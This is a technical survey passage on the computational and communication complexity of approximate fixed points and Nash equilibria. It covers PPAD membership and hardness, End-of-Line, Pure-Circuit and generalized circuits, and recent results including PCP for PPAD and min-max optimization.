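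Most of the rules that economists study have k of at most nm, including regret-based play, best-reply dynamics and many evolutionary models. In regret-based play, for example, each player only needs to know what each of their actions would have earned in the last round. There is a single probability distribution over games for which the expected number of rounds is exponential under all of these rules.

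The bound does not directly cover fictitious play, where players respond to the average past behaviour of each opponent, because these players need expected payoffs, which may depend on exponentially many entries of the payoff table. Babichenko extends the bound to rules of this kind only if small errors in the payoffs have a limited effect on behaviour.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

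In the query model, the whole game is unknown, but real players may know their own payoffs and lack only those of others. In an uncoupled dynamic, each player's behaviour depends only on their own payoff table and the history of play. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, and later Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour, observed that communication is the right measure of such a dynamic's speed. If Alice and Bob each have N actions, each round of play reveals about 2 log₂ N bits. An equilibrium that takes many bits of communication to find therefore takes many rounds to reach, however much each player computes privately.

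Hart and Mansour proved an exponential lower bound on the communication needed to find exact equilibria of n-player games. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, point out that this bound is only polynomial in the length of the equilibrium's description, so much of the communication may be spent writing down the answer. An approximate equilibrium of an N × N game needs only about log² N bits to describe, and each player can check their own part of it without communicating. A lower bound for approximate equilibria therefore has to show that finding this short answer takes a lot of communication.

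In *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Fixed Points*, Roughgarden and Weinstein (2016) studied a problem in which Alice knows a map f, Bob knows a map g, and they look for an approximate fixed point of the composition g(f(x)). They proved that deterministic protocols need a number of bits exponential in the dimension, assuming that an approximate fixed point exists. It may not exist, because their maps are defined on a very coarse grid. They calculated that improving one constant by a factor of 86 would also give strong bounds for Nash equilibria.

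The proof converts a query bound into a communication bound by splitting each secret bit between the players. One player holds a long list of bits and the other holds the secret bit's position in that list, so neither player alone learns anything about the secret bit. A theorem by Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie shows that no deterministic protocol can do much better than revealing the secret bits one at a time.

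Babichenko and Rubinstein split a hidden path in this way and embedded it in a map F. In the two-group game, Bob's payoff should reward him for matching F(x), but neither player knows F. Because F(x) depends only on a small part of the path near x, they added to Bob's action a guess of the nearby vertex and the positions he holds for it, and to Alice's action the bits at those positions. Each player earns more for guessing correctly, and Bob uses Alice's bits to compute F(x). Each payoff therefore depends only on what that player knows.

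They obtained a bound of N^c bits for two-player games and 2^(cn) bits for n players with two actions, for constant ε and some constant c > 0. The n-player bound holds even if a small fraction of players may act arbitrarily. Their 2016 proof covers deterministic protocols, and they later extended it to randomized ones.

Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the two-player lower bound to N^(2−o(1)), where o(1) tends to 0 as N grows. This nearly matches the obvious protocol, in which Alice sends her whole payoff table of N² entries. They compare it with the bounds for two easier kinds of equilibrium. One is the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to obey a mediator before they hear the recommendation.

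| Solution, for a small constant ε | Payoff queries | Bits of communication |
|---|---|---|
| ε-Nash | at least N^(2−o(1)) | at least N^(2−o(1)) |
| ε-correlated | at least order N | at most order N log N |
| ε-coarse correlated | order N, up to logarithmic factors | at most a power of log N |

The small ε is essential here too. For ε = 0.382, a protocol by Artur Czumaj and colleagues finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N.

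*On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation* (Ganor, Karthik C. S. and Pálvölgyi, 2019) proves the exponential bound for Roughgarden and Weinstein's problem with maps on the whole cube, where a fixed point always exists. The bound holds for randomized protocols and constant accuracy, in both the maximum norm and the averaged Euclidean norm. The same bound holds when F is the average of Alice's map and Bob's, and when Alice knows half of the coordinates of F and Bob knows the other half. The result also gives a simpler proof of Babichenko and Rubinstein's N^c bound, but not of the stronger N^(2−o(1)) bound.

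In low dimensions, a problem can require far fewer bits of communication than queries. Ganor and colleagues consider a subdivided simplex with a Sperner labelling, where Alice knows the positions of some of the labels and Bob knows the rest. In dimension four or less, they can find a panchromatic simplex with on the order of log² P bits, where P is the number of grid points. When the dimension grows in proportion to log P, the number of bits they need rises to at least a fixed power of P.

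## PPAD and why approximate fixed points belong to it

The bounds so far count queries or bits of communication. Under white-box access, the evidence of difficulty comes from reductions between problems. An approximate fixed point always exists, so the usual comparison with NP-complete problems fails here.

### Total search problems

A search problem is total if every instance has a solution. In the 1980s Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou defined TFNP, the class of total search problems whose solutions have length at most polynomial in the length of the instance and can be checked in polynomial time. Factoring whole numbers is one example.

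A problem in TFNP is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Goldberg gives a short proof, credited to Megiddo, in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011). Suppose we could reduce satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of making a logical formula true, to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. Then one polynomial-time algorithm would turn each formula into a game, and another would turn any ε-Nash equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the correct answer "unsatisfiable".

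An unsatisfiable formula's game also has an ε-Nash equilibrium, because every game does. That equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, since anyone could construct the game, check the equilibrium and run the second algorithm. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP. According to Goldberg, complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

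The argument needs both properties of TFNP: a solution always exists, and we can check it efficiently. A shortest tour through a list of cities always exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to check that a tour is the shortest, and finding one is NP-hard. We can easily check whether an equilibrium gives a player at least a certain payoff, but such an equilibrium may not exist, and finding one is also NP-hard.

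TFNP probably has no complete problem, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a search problem is total. *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* (Papadimitriou, 1994) therefore groups total problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed") contains the problems whose solutions exist because a directed path with a beginning must also have an end.

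### End-of-Line

An instance of End-of-Line consists of two circuits, S (successor) and P (predecessor), that each map b-bit strings to b-bit strings. They define a directed graph on all 2^b strings, with an edge from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Every string has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated points. The string 00...0 has no predecessor, which we express by P(00...0) = 00...0, and S(00...0) is a different string.

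The task is to find a string x with P(S(x)) ≠ x, or a string x other than 00...0 with S(P(x)) ≠ x. Here is an example with b = 3:

| x | P(x) | S(x) | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 101 | given start of a path |
| 101 | 000 | 011 | middle of that path |
| 011 | 101 | 011 | end of that path (solution) |
| 110 | 110 | 001 | start of another path (solution) |
| 001 | 110 | 001 | end of the other path (solution) |
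| 010 | 111 | 111 | on a cycle |
| 111 | 010 | 010 | on the same cycle |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | isolated |

A solution always exists because each edge leaves one vertex and enters another. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) puts this in terms of degrees: over the whole graph, the numbers of incoming and outgoing edges have the same total. Since 000 has one more edge out than in, some other vertex must have one more in than out. (If P does not undo the first step from 00...0, then 00...0 itself counts as a solution.)

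We can solve this example by inspection. For b = 200, the circuits may still have only a few thousand gates, but the graph has about 10^60 vertices. We could check every string or follow the path from 00...0, but both can take exponential time.

Any end of any path is a valid answer. Papadimitriou shows that requiring the end of the path that starts at 00...0 would make the problem as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Every such computation has a reversible version, in which each state of the machine has at most one predecessor. Its states form a path from the initial state to the final one, which contains the answer. A proposed answer to this version would also be hard to check. One can tell immediately from S and P that 001 in the example is an end, but not whether its path began at 000. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional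 Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015) points out that End-of-Line belongs to NP because it accepts every end.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. A reduction again consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. One turns each instance of the problem into circuits S and P, and the other turns every solution for S and P into a solution of the original instance. PPAD has several equivalent definitions. Papadimitriou's original one uses Turing machines, and *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) uses piecewise-linear arithmetic circuits.

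If we ignore the direction of the edges, we get the class PPA, which contains PPAD. In one PPA problem, we are given a graph with three edges at every vertex and a closed tour that visits each vertex once, and we must find a second such tour. A path of small changes leads from one tour to another, but from the middle of the path we could not tell which way it runs. Papadimitriou leaves open whether PPA equals PPAD. To place fixed points in PPAD, we therefore need a rule that gives every edge a direction.

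### The graph behind a map

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that weak approximation is in PPAD for every family of maps that satisfies two conditions. A family has one map for each instance of a problem, such as one for each game.

- **Polynomial-time computation.** The domain is a bounded region described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For any rational point x in it, F(x) is rational, and we can compute it in time polynomial in the length of x and of the instance.
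- **Polynomial continuity.** For every rational ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that points within δ of each other have images within ε of each other. The number of bits in δ is polynomial in the length of ε and of the instance.

A Lipschitz map satisfies the continuity condition with δ = ε/L, so L may be exponentially large in the length of the instance.

As in Kirk's extension of Brouwer's theorem, the proof first encloses the domain in a simplex. Kirk's extension sends each point outside the domain to the nearest point in it, but this proof moves the point straight towards a fixed interior point until it reaches the domain. If the domain is flat, the point first moves into the same plane. This takes only linear programming and arithmetic. The search may find a point y outside the original domain, but the image of y lies inside. If y has a small enough residual, its image also has a small residual,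 by continuity.

The graph uses Kuhn's cells, the labels 0 to d from Sperner's lemma, and the extra outer layer that leaves a single outside door. A node is a cell whose corners carry all the labels from 0 to d − 1, with or without label d. The node's string gives the coordinates of one corner and the order of the other corners. Strings that do not describe such a cell become isolated points.

An edge joins two nodes if they share a door, which is a face with the labels 0 to d − 1. As before, a panchromatic cell has one door and every other node has two. The outside door belongs to the starting cell, which we identify with 00...0. Paths therefore end only at the starting cell and the panchromatic cells, and every point of a panchromatic cell has a small residual.

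### Reading the direction from the cell

Scarf's and Kuhn's algorithms choose the next face by keeping track of the one they came through. S and P cannot do this because their only input is the current cell. Adding a bit to each string to record the face of entry would turn every cell into two nodes and give every path a copy that runs backwards. The backward copy of the first path would end at a second copy of the starting cell. That node would be a valid solution of End-of-Line, but anyone could write it down immediately without learning anything about F.

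Etessami and Yannakakis instead compute the direction from the cell alone. In the cyclic order of a cell's corners, each step raises one coordinate by a grid step and lowers the previous coordinate by the same amount. (Coordinate d comes before coordinate 0.) Once round the cycle, every coordinate has risen exactly once. For a given face, we start at the corner opposite it, go round the cycle and write down two lists:

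- the coordinates, in the order in which they rise;
- the labels of the face's corners, in the order in which we meet them.

Each list is a permutation. It is even if an even number of swaps puts it in increasing order, and odd otherwise. The edge leaves the cell if one permutation is even and the other odd, and enters it otherwise.

We can test this on the walk through three triangles in the earlier example, where F shifts the coordinates cyclically by one place. The vertices of the middle triangle, in cyclic order, are (2,2,0), (2,1,1) and (1,2,1), with labels 1, 0 and 1.

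| Triangle | Shared edge | Coordinates | Labels | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2,2,0)–(2,1,1) | 1, 2, 0 (even) | 1, 0 (odd) | out |
| Middle | (2,2,0)–(2,1,1) | 0, 2, 1 (odd) | 1, 0 (odd) | in |
| Middle | (2,1,1)–(1,2,1) | 2, 1, 0 (odd) | 0, 1 (even) | out |
| Last | (2,1,1)–(1,2,1) | 0, 1, 2 (even) | 0, 1 (even) | in |

The edges point in the direction of the walk. In two dimensions, the rule means crossing every door with the corner labelled 0 on the same side, which is how Papadimitriou directs the edges.

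The rule works in general. The corners of a face come in the same order in the cells on either side of it, so the list of labels does not change. In the list of coordinates, the first and last entries trade places, and this single swap changes the sign. An edge that leaves one cell therefore enters the other.

We also need to show that a cell with two doors has one edge in and one edge out. Suppose the corner opposite one door has the same label as the k-th corner after it. To get the lists for the other door, we rotate the list of d + 1 coordinates by k places, which takes kd swaps. In the list of d labels, we move the repeated label to the front with k − 1 swaps and then rotate the list by k places with k(d − 1) swaps. The total is

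kd + (k − 1) + k(d − 1) = 2kd − 1,

which is odd. Exactly one of the two permutations therefore changes sign, and the two edges have opposite directions.

### What fails without the two conditions

Without polynomial continuity, there may be no short answer. Let K = 2^(2^k), and let F be the map of [0,1] that equals 1 up to x = 1/2, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1/2 + 1/K, and stays at 0 after that. This map satisfies the first condition. If a fraction p/q is greater than 1/2, it is greater by at least 1/(2q), so F(p/q) = 0 unless q is more than K/2. A fraction with such a large denominator is so long that F(p/q) can be computed exactly in time polynomial in the fraction's length.

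However, every point with residual below 1/2 lies strictly between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/K, where every fraction has a denominator of at least about 2^k bits, which is too long to write down when k = 100. Weak approximation is then not even in TFNP. The proof fails at the choice of grid, because the grid step would have to be so small that encoding a single cell would take an exponentially long string.

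The map x^(2^k) on [0,1] has the opposite problem. Its slope is at most 2^k, so it satisfies the continuity condition, and k squarings are enough to compute it. But its value at 1/2 is 1/2^(2^k), which takes about 2^k binary digits to write out. The labels for this map are still obvious, because it lowers every x strictly between 0 and 1. In general, though, finding a label may require comparing two numbers this long, each given by a circuit. Nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time, so in such cases the proof doesn't give polynomial-size circuits for S and P. Goldberg adds that F must be computable in polynomial time for answers to be easy to check.

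Papadimitriou's version of the problem satisfies both conditions by design. A program computes the displacement at each point of a grid with spacing 1/N, no displacement exceeds 1/N², and interpolation defines F between the grid points.

### Exponentially small errors

The accuracy ε is part of the input, and ε = 2^-k takes only about k bits to write, so ε can be exponentially small in the length of the input. The grid is then exponentially large, but the reduction must still run in time polynomial in the input length. It can do so because it only builds the circuits that find the neighbours of a given cell, without listing all the cells.

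For example, take d = 10, L = 2 and ε = 10^-28. With Etessami and Yannakakis's grid step of ε/44, the simplex has about 3 × 10^296 cells. A string of about 1,000 bits is enough to identify any one of them, with 99 bits for each of the ten coordinates and 22 for the order of the corners. Halving ε adds ten bits to the string and multiplies the number of cells by about 1,000.

Such a reduction is fast, but the search it sets up may be slow. Membership in PPAD shows that we can check an answer to weak approximation by computing F(x) once, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line would solve the problem. It does not provide such an algorithm. It also does not guarantee that the answer is close to a fixed point, since a path may end in a panchromatic cell that contains none.

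### From Nash's map to ε-Nash equilibria and back

To place ε-Nash equilibria in PPAD, we apply the theorem to Nash's map and convert the result. For a player with at most m actions, we write φ_j = max{0, g_j}, where g_j is again the gain from switching entirely to action j, and Φ for the sum of all the φ_j. Nash's map then changes the probability x_j by

(φ_j − x_jΦ) / (1 + Φ).

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no φ_j exceeds ε, so Φ is at most mε. Both terms in the numerator lie between 0 and mε, and the denominator is at least 1. The residual is therefore at most mε, slightly below the earlier bound of (m + 1)ε.

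The other direction takes more work, because the two terms might nearly cancel even when the gains are large. To prove the earlier bound, take ε ≤ 1 and a residual below ε²/(4c²m³), where c is 1 plus the largest range of any player's payoffs. Since 1 + Φ is at most cm, every action satisfies

|φ_j − x_jΦ| < ε²/(4cm²).

We call an action poor if it earns less than the player's current average. A poor action has φ_j = 0, so the inequality becomes x_jΦ < ε²/(4cm²). If some poor action has probability at least ε/(2cm²), then Φ < ε/2, and no switch gains more than ε.

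Otherwise every poor action has probability below ε/(2cm²). The gains and losses relative to the average cancel when weighted by probability, so the sum of all x_jφ_j equals the total weighted loss of the poor actions, which is below ε/(2m). Let action 1 have the largest gain.

- If x_1 > 1/(2m), then x_1φ_1 < ε/(2m) implies φ_1 < ε.
- If x_1 ≤ 1/(2m), then x_1Φ is at most φ_1/2, because Φ is at most mφ_1. The inequality for action 1 then gives φ_1 < ε²/(2cm²), which is less than ε.

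The square in this bound is needed. If a player with two actions puts probability 0.01 on the one that earns 1 less, switching to the other action gains 0.01, but Nash's map changes each probability by only 0.01²/1.01, or about 0.0001. For payoffs between 0 and 1, ten actions and ε = 0.01, Etessami and Yannakakis's bound requires a residual of about 6 × 10^-9. Requiring such a small residual does not affect membership in PPAD, because squaring ε only doubles its number of digits.

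Nash's map satisfies both conditions of the theorem. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, show that with n players and payoffs between 0 and U, its Lipschitz constant is at most

1 + 2Unm(m + 1).

"The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium" proves that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD by working directly on the product of the players' simplices. A path ends when it reaches a cell that has the labels of all of one player's actions. For three players with ten actions each and a maximum payoff of U = 1, the bound on the Lipschitz constant of Nash's function is 661. A grid with about 2.6 × 10^12 steps per unit is then fine enough to guarantee a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, so each probability takes 42 bits.

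Nash's formula also applies to markets. If x_j is the price of good j and g_j is its excess demand (demand minus supply), the fixed points are the equilibrium prices. Finding approximate fixed points of this map is in PPAD if the map satisfies the two conditions, which depends on the demand functions.

Goldberg observes that any proof that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD must also prove that one exists. End-of-Line always has a solution, and the reduction turns that solution into an ε-Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem then follows by the same limit argument as Brouwer's.

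## PPAD-hardness, from tiny errors to constant ones

A problem in PPAD may still be easy. To show that it is as hard as any problem in the class, we reduce End-of-Line to it by turning any circuits S and P into an instance of the problem in which every solution gives an end. The problem is then PPAD-hard, and if it also belongs to PPAD, it is PPAD-complete. Finding weak approximate fixed points and finding ε-Nash equilibria are both PPAD-complete, but how large ε can be for these problems to remain hard depends on the dimension and on the kind of game.

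### From circuits to a game

The reduction to maps uses the tubes from the query lower bounds, but F now contains every path and cycle of the graph instead of one hidden path. A circuit for F finds the vertex nearest to x, runs S and P on it, and computes the push at x. Points with a small residual occur only near the ends of paths.

Next, we make players compute F. Each number in the computation becomes the probability that some player chooses action 1 rather than action 0. Suppose X and Y play 1 with probabilities x and y, and we want a player Z to play 1 with probability x + y. We add a helper W with actions A and B.

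| Player and action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| W plays A | 1 for each of X and Y who plays 1 |
| W plays B | 1 if Z plays 1 |
| Z plays 1 | 1 if W plays A |
| Z plays 0 | 1 if W plays B |

W's expected payoff is x + y from playing A and z from playing B. Take x = 0.3, y = 0.4 and a 0.01-well-supported equilibrium. If z were above 0.71, W would play only B, so Z would play only 0, and z would be 0. If z were below 0.69, W would play only A, so Z would play only 1, and z would be 1. Both are impossible, so z lies between 0.69 and 0.71. In general, z is within ε of x + y, or of 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The payoffs of X and Y do not depend on W or Z, so the gadget does not affect its inputs, and Z can serve as an input to other gadgets.

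Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou built gadgets of this kind for every operation a circuit needs. The delicate one is the comparison gadget, in which Z earns y from action 1 and x from action 0. Then z is 1 when y exceeds x by more than ε, and 0 when x exceeds y by more than ε. When x and y are closer than that, z can be anything. No gadget can compare exactly, because its output could then be fed back so that it had to output 1 if its own output was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No value satisfies that rule, so the game would have no equilibrium, but every game has one.

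Comparators extract the binary digits of x, which the gadgets for S and P use as input. If x is too close to a point where a digit changes, that digit may be meaningless. The proof therefore evaluates F at several nearby points, arranged so that only a few can have this problem, and averages the results. Copying gadgets feed F(x) back into x, so x must be close to F(x) in any equilibrium.

The resulting game has many players, each affected by only a few others. To reduce the number of players, we divide them into groups and give each group a lawyer. Each lawyer chooses one client and an action for that client. A side game similar to matching pennies makes the lawyers choose each of their clients about equally often. Proofs in 2005 and 2006 reduced the number of players from four to three and then, in work by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, to two.

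The lawyers weaken the hardness result in one respect. A lawyer with 1,000 clients plays for each of them about a thousandth of the time, so a bad choice for one client barely lowers the lawyer's payoff. A constant error in the large game therefore becomes an error of at most order 1/1000 in the small one.

### Exponentially small and inverse polynomial errors

Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that approximating fixed points is PPAD-complete in three dimensions, when ε is exponentially small in the length of the input. The first hardness proofs for Nash equilibria also needed an exponentially small ε. In a fixed dimension d, a tiny ε is unavoidable unless PPAD = P, because searching the whole grid of about (L/ε)^d points takes polynomial time when L/ε is polynomial.

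Chen and Deng later proved that two dimensions are also enough. Paths in three dimensions can pass over each other, but in the plane they may have to cross. Where two paths cross, we can reconnect them so that each leaves along the other's continuation and they no longer touch. This may change which start leads to which end, and may split off a cycle, but it creates no new ends. Since End-of-Line accepts any end, the solutions are the same. In one dimension, bisection solves the problem.

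Hardness at a larger ε requires more dimensions. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng repeatedly folded a long, fine grid into a new dimension, like a strip of paper. This turns an exponentially fine grid in a few dimensions into a coarse grid in many. They proved that for some constant c, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player is PPAD-hard for ε = 1/N^c, which also implies hardness for randomly perturbed payoffs. So unless PPAD = P, no algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε.

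Their proof introduced generalized circuits, which are now a standard starting point for hardness proofs. Each variable takes a value in [0,1] and is the output of one gate, such as addition, comparison or OR, and the gates may form cycles. The ε-GCircuit problem is to find values that satisfy every gate to within ε.

Rubinstein was the first to prove PPAD-hardness for a constant ε. In *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*, he proved it for Lipschitz maps in many dimensions and for games with many players, a constant number of actions and payoffs given by a circuit. All of his hard games have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Such an equilibrium is easy to check, but there are exponentially many profiles to search. He later proved that ε-GCircuit is also hard for some constant ε, which extended the result to games where each player interacts with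 only a few others. The proof did not give a useful value for the constant.

### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, obtained explicit constants by starting from a problem without arithmetic. Each node of a Pure-Circuit has the value 0, 1 or ⊥ ("neither"). The original version has three kinds of gate.

| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 | 1 |
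| NOT | 1 | 0 |
| NOT | ⊥ | anything |
| OR | at least one 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| OR | any other pair | anything |
| PURIFY (two outputs) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PURIFY | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | at least one output is 0 or 1 |

Every node is the output of exactly one gate, cycles are allowed, and the task is to find values that satisfy all the gates. Without PURIFY the task would be trivial, because we could set every node to ⊥. But if PURIFY had to turn ⊥ into two bits, some circuits would have no solution. Suppose a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate has input v and output u. If u is 0 or 1, then v equals u, and the NOT gate is not satisfied. So u must be ⊥. If v were a bit, the NOT gate would make u a bit, so v must also be ⊥, and w can be 0 or 1.

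Applying PURIFY repeatedly turns one value into many copies, at most one of which is ⊥. If the input u is ⊥, at most one of the gate's two outputs is ⊥, and purifying both outputs gives four copies, again with at most one ⊥. To evaluate a Boolean circuit with 20 input bits, for example, we can purify each bit into 1,000 copies and run the circuit once on each set of copies. At most 20 of the 1,000 runs then have an input of ⊥. This replaces the averaging over nearby points in the earlier proofs. The hardness proof uses this method to run a circuit that computes the signs of F(x) − x at grid points, and further gates feed the results back into the coordinates.

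The gates tolerate large errors because each of them restores exact bits, so errors don't accumulate as they do in a chain of additions. For example, a NOT gate whose input is exactly 0 must output exactly 1. Any number strictly between 0 and 1 counts as ⊥, and most gates put no constraint on their output when the input is ⊥.

We can see how much error this allows in a two-action polymatrix game, where each player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, has to use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A player has the value 0 if they never play action 1, the value 1 if they always do, and ⊥ otherwise. Let u be the probability that the input player plays 1. Two output players, V and W, can implement PURIFY with these expected payoffs:

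| | Action 1 | Action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| V | u | (1 − u)/3 |
| W | u/3 | 1 − u |

V earns (4u − 1)/3 more from action 1 than from action 0, and W earns (4u − 3)/3 more. In a 0.3-well-supported equilibrium, V can randomize only if u is between 0.025 and 0.475, and W only if u is between 0.525 and 0.975, so they never both randomize. If u is 0 or 1, both copy it. The two intervals are disjoint for every ε below 1/3 and meet at u = 1/2 when ε = 1/3.

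The remaining logic needs only a NOR gate, whose output is 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either is 1. If the input players play 1 with probabilities u and v, we let the output player earn (u + v)/2 from action 0 and 1/3 − (u + v)/6 from action 1. Action 1 is better by 1/3 when both inputs are 0, and action 0 is better by at least 1/3 when either is 1. This gate also works for every ε below 1/3, so finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard for all these ε. Deligkas and colleagues proved that 1/3 is the exact threshold by giving a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3.

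For ε-GCircuit, they proved hardness for every ε below 1/10. The only known algorithm worked for ε of at least 1/2, where setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies all the gates. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) closed this gap by showing that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε from 1/6 upwards. The hardness proof builds PURIFY from twelve gates. The algorithm starts with no information about any variable and uses the gates to narrow down the values of their outputs step by step. When ε = 1/6, it sets each variable to 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6.

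An algorithm for ε = 1/6 does not automatically work for larger ε, because a larger ε can make a gate stricter. With ε = 1/6, a NOT gate with input 0.18 may output 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the same input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8.

### Letting some gates fail

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that ε-GCircuit remains PPAD-hard for some constants ε and δ even if a fraction δ of the gates may fail completely. They called the conjecture "PCP for PPAD", after the analogous theorem for NP on probabilistically checkable proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture, generated by one of its models. The proof uses a quasilinear reduction, which enlarges the instance by little more than a constant factor.

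The fraction δ can't be very large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε > 0 and every δ above 1/5. The algorithm deletes a limited number of variables so that the rest of the circuit splits into pieces of constant size, then solves each piece by brute force, so only the gates of the deleted variables can fail. It then compares the result with a simple assignment and keeps the better one. A similar method works for δ above 1/8 in versions of Pure-Circuit where each node is the input of exactly one gate.

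The conjecture matters most where one participant's mistake barely affects the total error. In markets, for example, a small overall error may leave a few buyers with very bad bundles. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the conjecture has an equivalent form in terms of Pure-Circuit, which is easier to use. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses this form to study markets that assign items to people who pay with artificial money. Its hardness proof works for a constant error if we assume the conjecture, but otherwise only for an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the market.

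### Two players and a constant error

Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player is unlikely to be PPAD-hard when ε is constant, because Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm in 2003 that takes time N^O(log N). The algorithm works because every such game has an approximate equilibrium with a very short description.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Take an exact equilibrium, draw k actions at random from each player's strategy, and let each player choose uniformly from their own k draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this changes the expected payoff of a given action by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are 2N actions in total, so if

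k > 2 ln(4N)/ε²,

some draw changes none of these payoffs by more than ε/2. Every drawn action was a best reply before, so it is now within ε of the best reply, and we have an ε-well-supported equilibrium. The algorithm tries all pairs of lists of length k, at most N^(2k) in number, and checks each one. It does not need to know the exact equilibrium.

For N = 1000 and ε = 0.1, k is 1,659 and the bound is about 10^9954 pairs. An exact algorithm could try all 2^2000 (about 10^602) pairs of sets of actions and solve a linear program for each. By this count, the approximate method is faster only with about 36,000 actions or more.

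If End-of-Line had a polynomial-time reduction to this problem, it would have an algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time. Rubinstein therefore asked whether N^O(log N) is the best possible running time. He assumed the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD", which states that End-of-Line with circuits of size s takes time 2^Ω̃(s). The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than s by a power of log s. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant ε for which every algorithm needs time

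N^(log^(1−o(1)) N).

This matches the algorithm up to the o(1). The proof turns a circuit of size s into a game with N = 2^(s^(1/2+o(1))) actions, so s is about (log N)² and 2^s is about N^(log N).

In a game of this size, one action can hold only about √s bits, and a payoff depends on just one action of each player. So Bob's payoff for matching a coordinate of F(x) can depend on only about √s bits of Alice's point x. But Rubinstein's map uses an error-correcting code, in which a typical coordinate depends on a constant fraction of all the bits.

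He dealt with this by rewriting End-of-Line so that each step changes only a constant number of bits and a short counter shows which ones. With a linear code, the change in the code word then depends only on those bits. The rewritten problem is defined only for some strings, so he added a proof of validity to each code word. A player can check this proof, and compute its successor, by reading roughly √s coordinates. Finally, each side of the game has one lawyer who represents all its players.

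The hypothesis is stronger than PPAD ≠ P, and its best-known relative has turned out to be false. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals per clause, takes time 2^(ct) for t variables and some constant c > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refute it, with a running time of

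2^O(t log log t / √log t).

This reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log t. The PPAD version allows for such factors, so an equally fast algorithm for End-of-Line would not contradict it, and Rubinstein's bound would stand. The new algorithms make no practical difference yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the OpenAI algorithm with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

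An algorithm for 3SAT with running time 2^(t^0.99) would also refute the hypothesis for PPAD, because the statement "x is an end" can be written as a 3SAT formula whose length is proportional to s. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability has no such algorithm, and Brunner and colleagues consider the conjecture still plausible.

### Min-max optimization

In min-max optimization, one player chooses x to minimize a smooth function f(x, y) while the other chooses y to maximize it. A natural method is gradient descent-ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill in x and uphill in y. This may not converge. For example, when f(x, y) = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), each step inside the unit square moves the point slightly further from the solution at the centre. Its fixed points are the points where, to first order, neither player can improve with a small change.

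*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* had proved that approximating such a point is PPAD-hard and takes exponentially many queries, but only for constraints that link x and y. The proof depended heavily on this link and applied even to functions that are concave in y. Without the link, polynomially many queries are enough for such functions.

In 2026, Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness for independent constraints, which are the usual case. They reduced from Pure-Circuit because its gates can tolerate the errors in their construction. The reduction gives no lower bound on queries, because a Pure-Circuit instance has no hidden part and an algorithm with unlimited computing power can solve it without making a query.

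*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* obtains a query bound by adding an oracle gate, which outputs an unknown Boolean function of its many inputs. The output must be correct only if every input is 0 or 1, and the other gates have similarly weak requirements.

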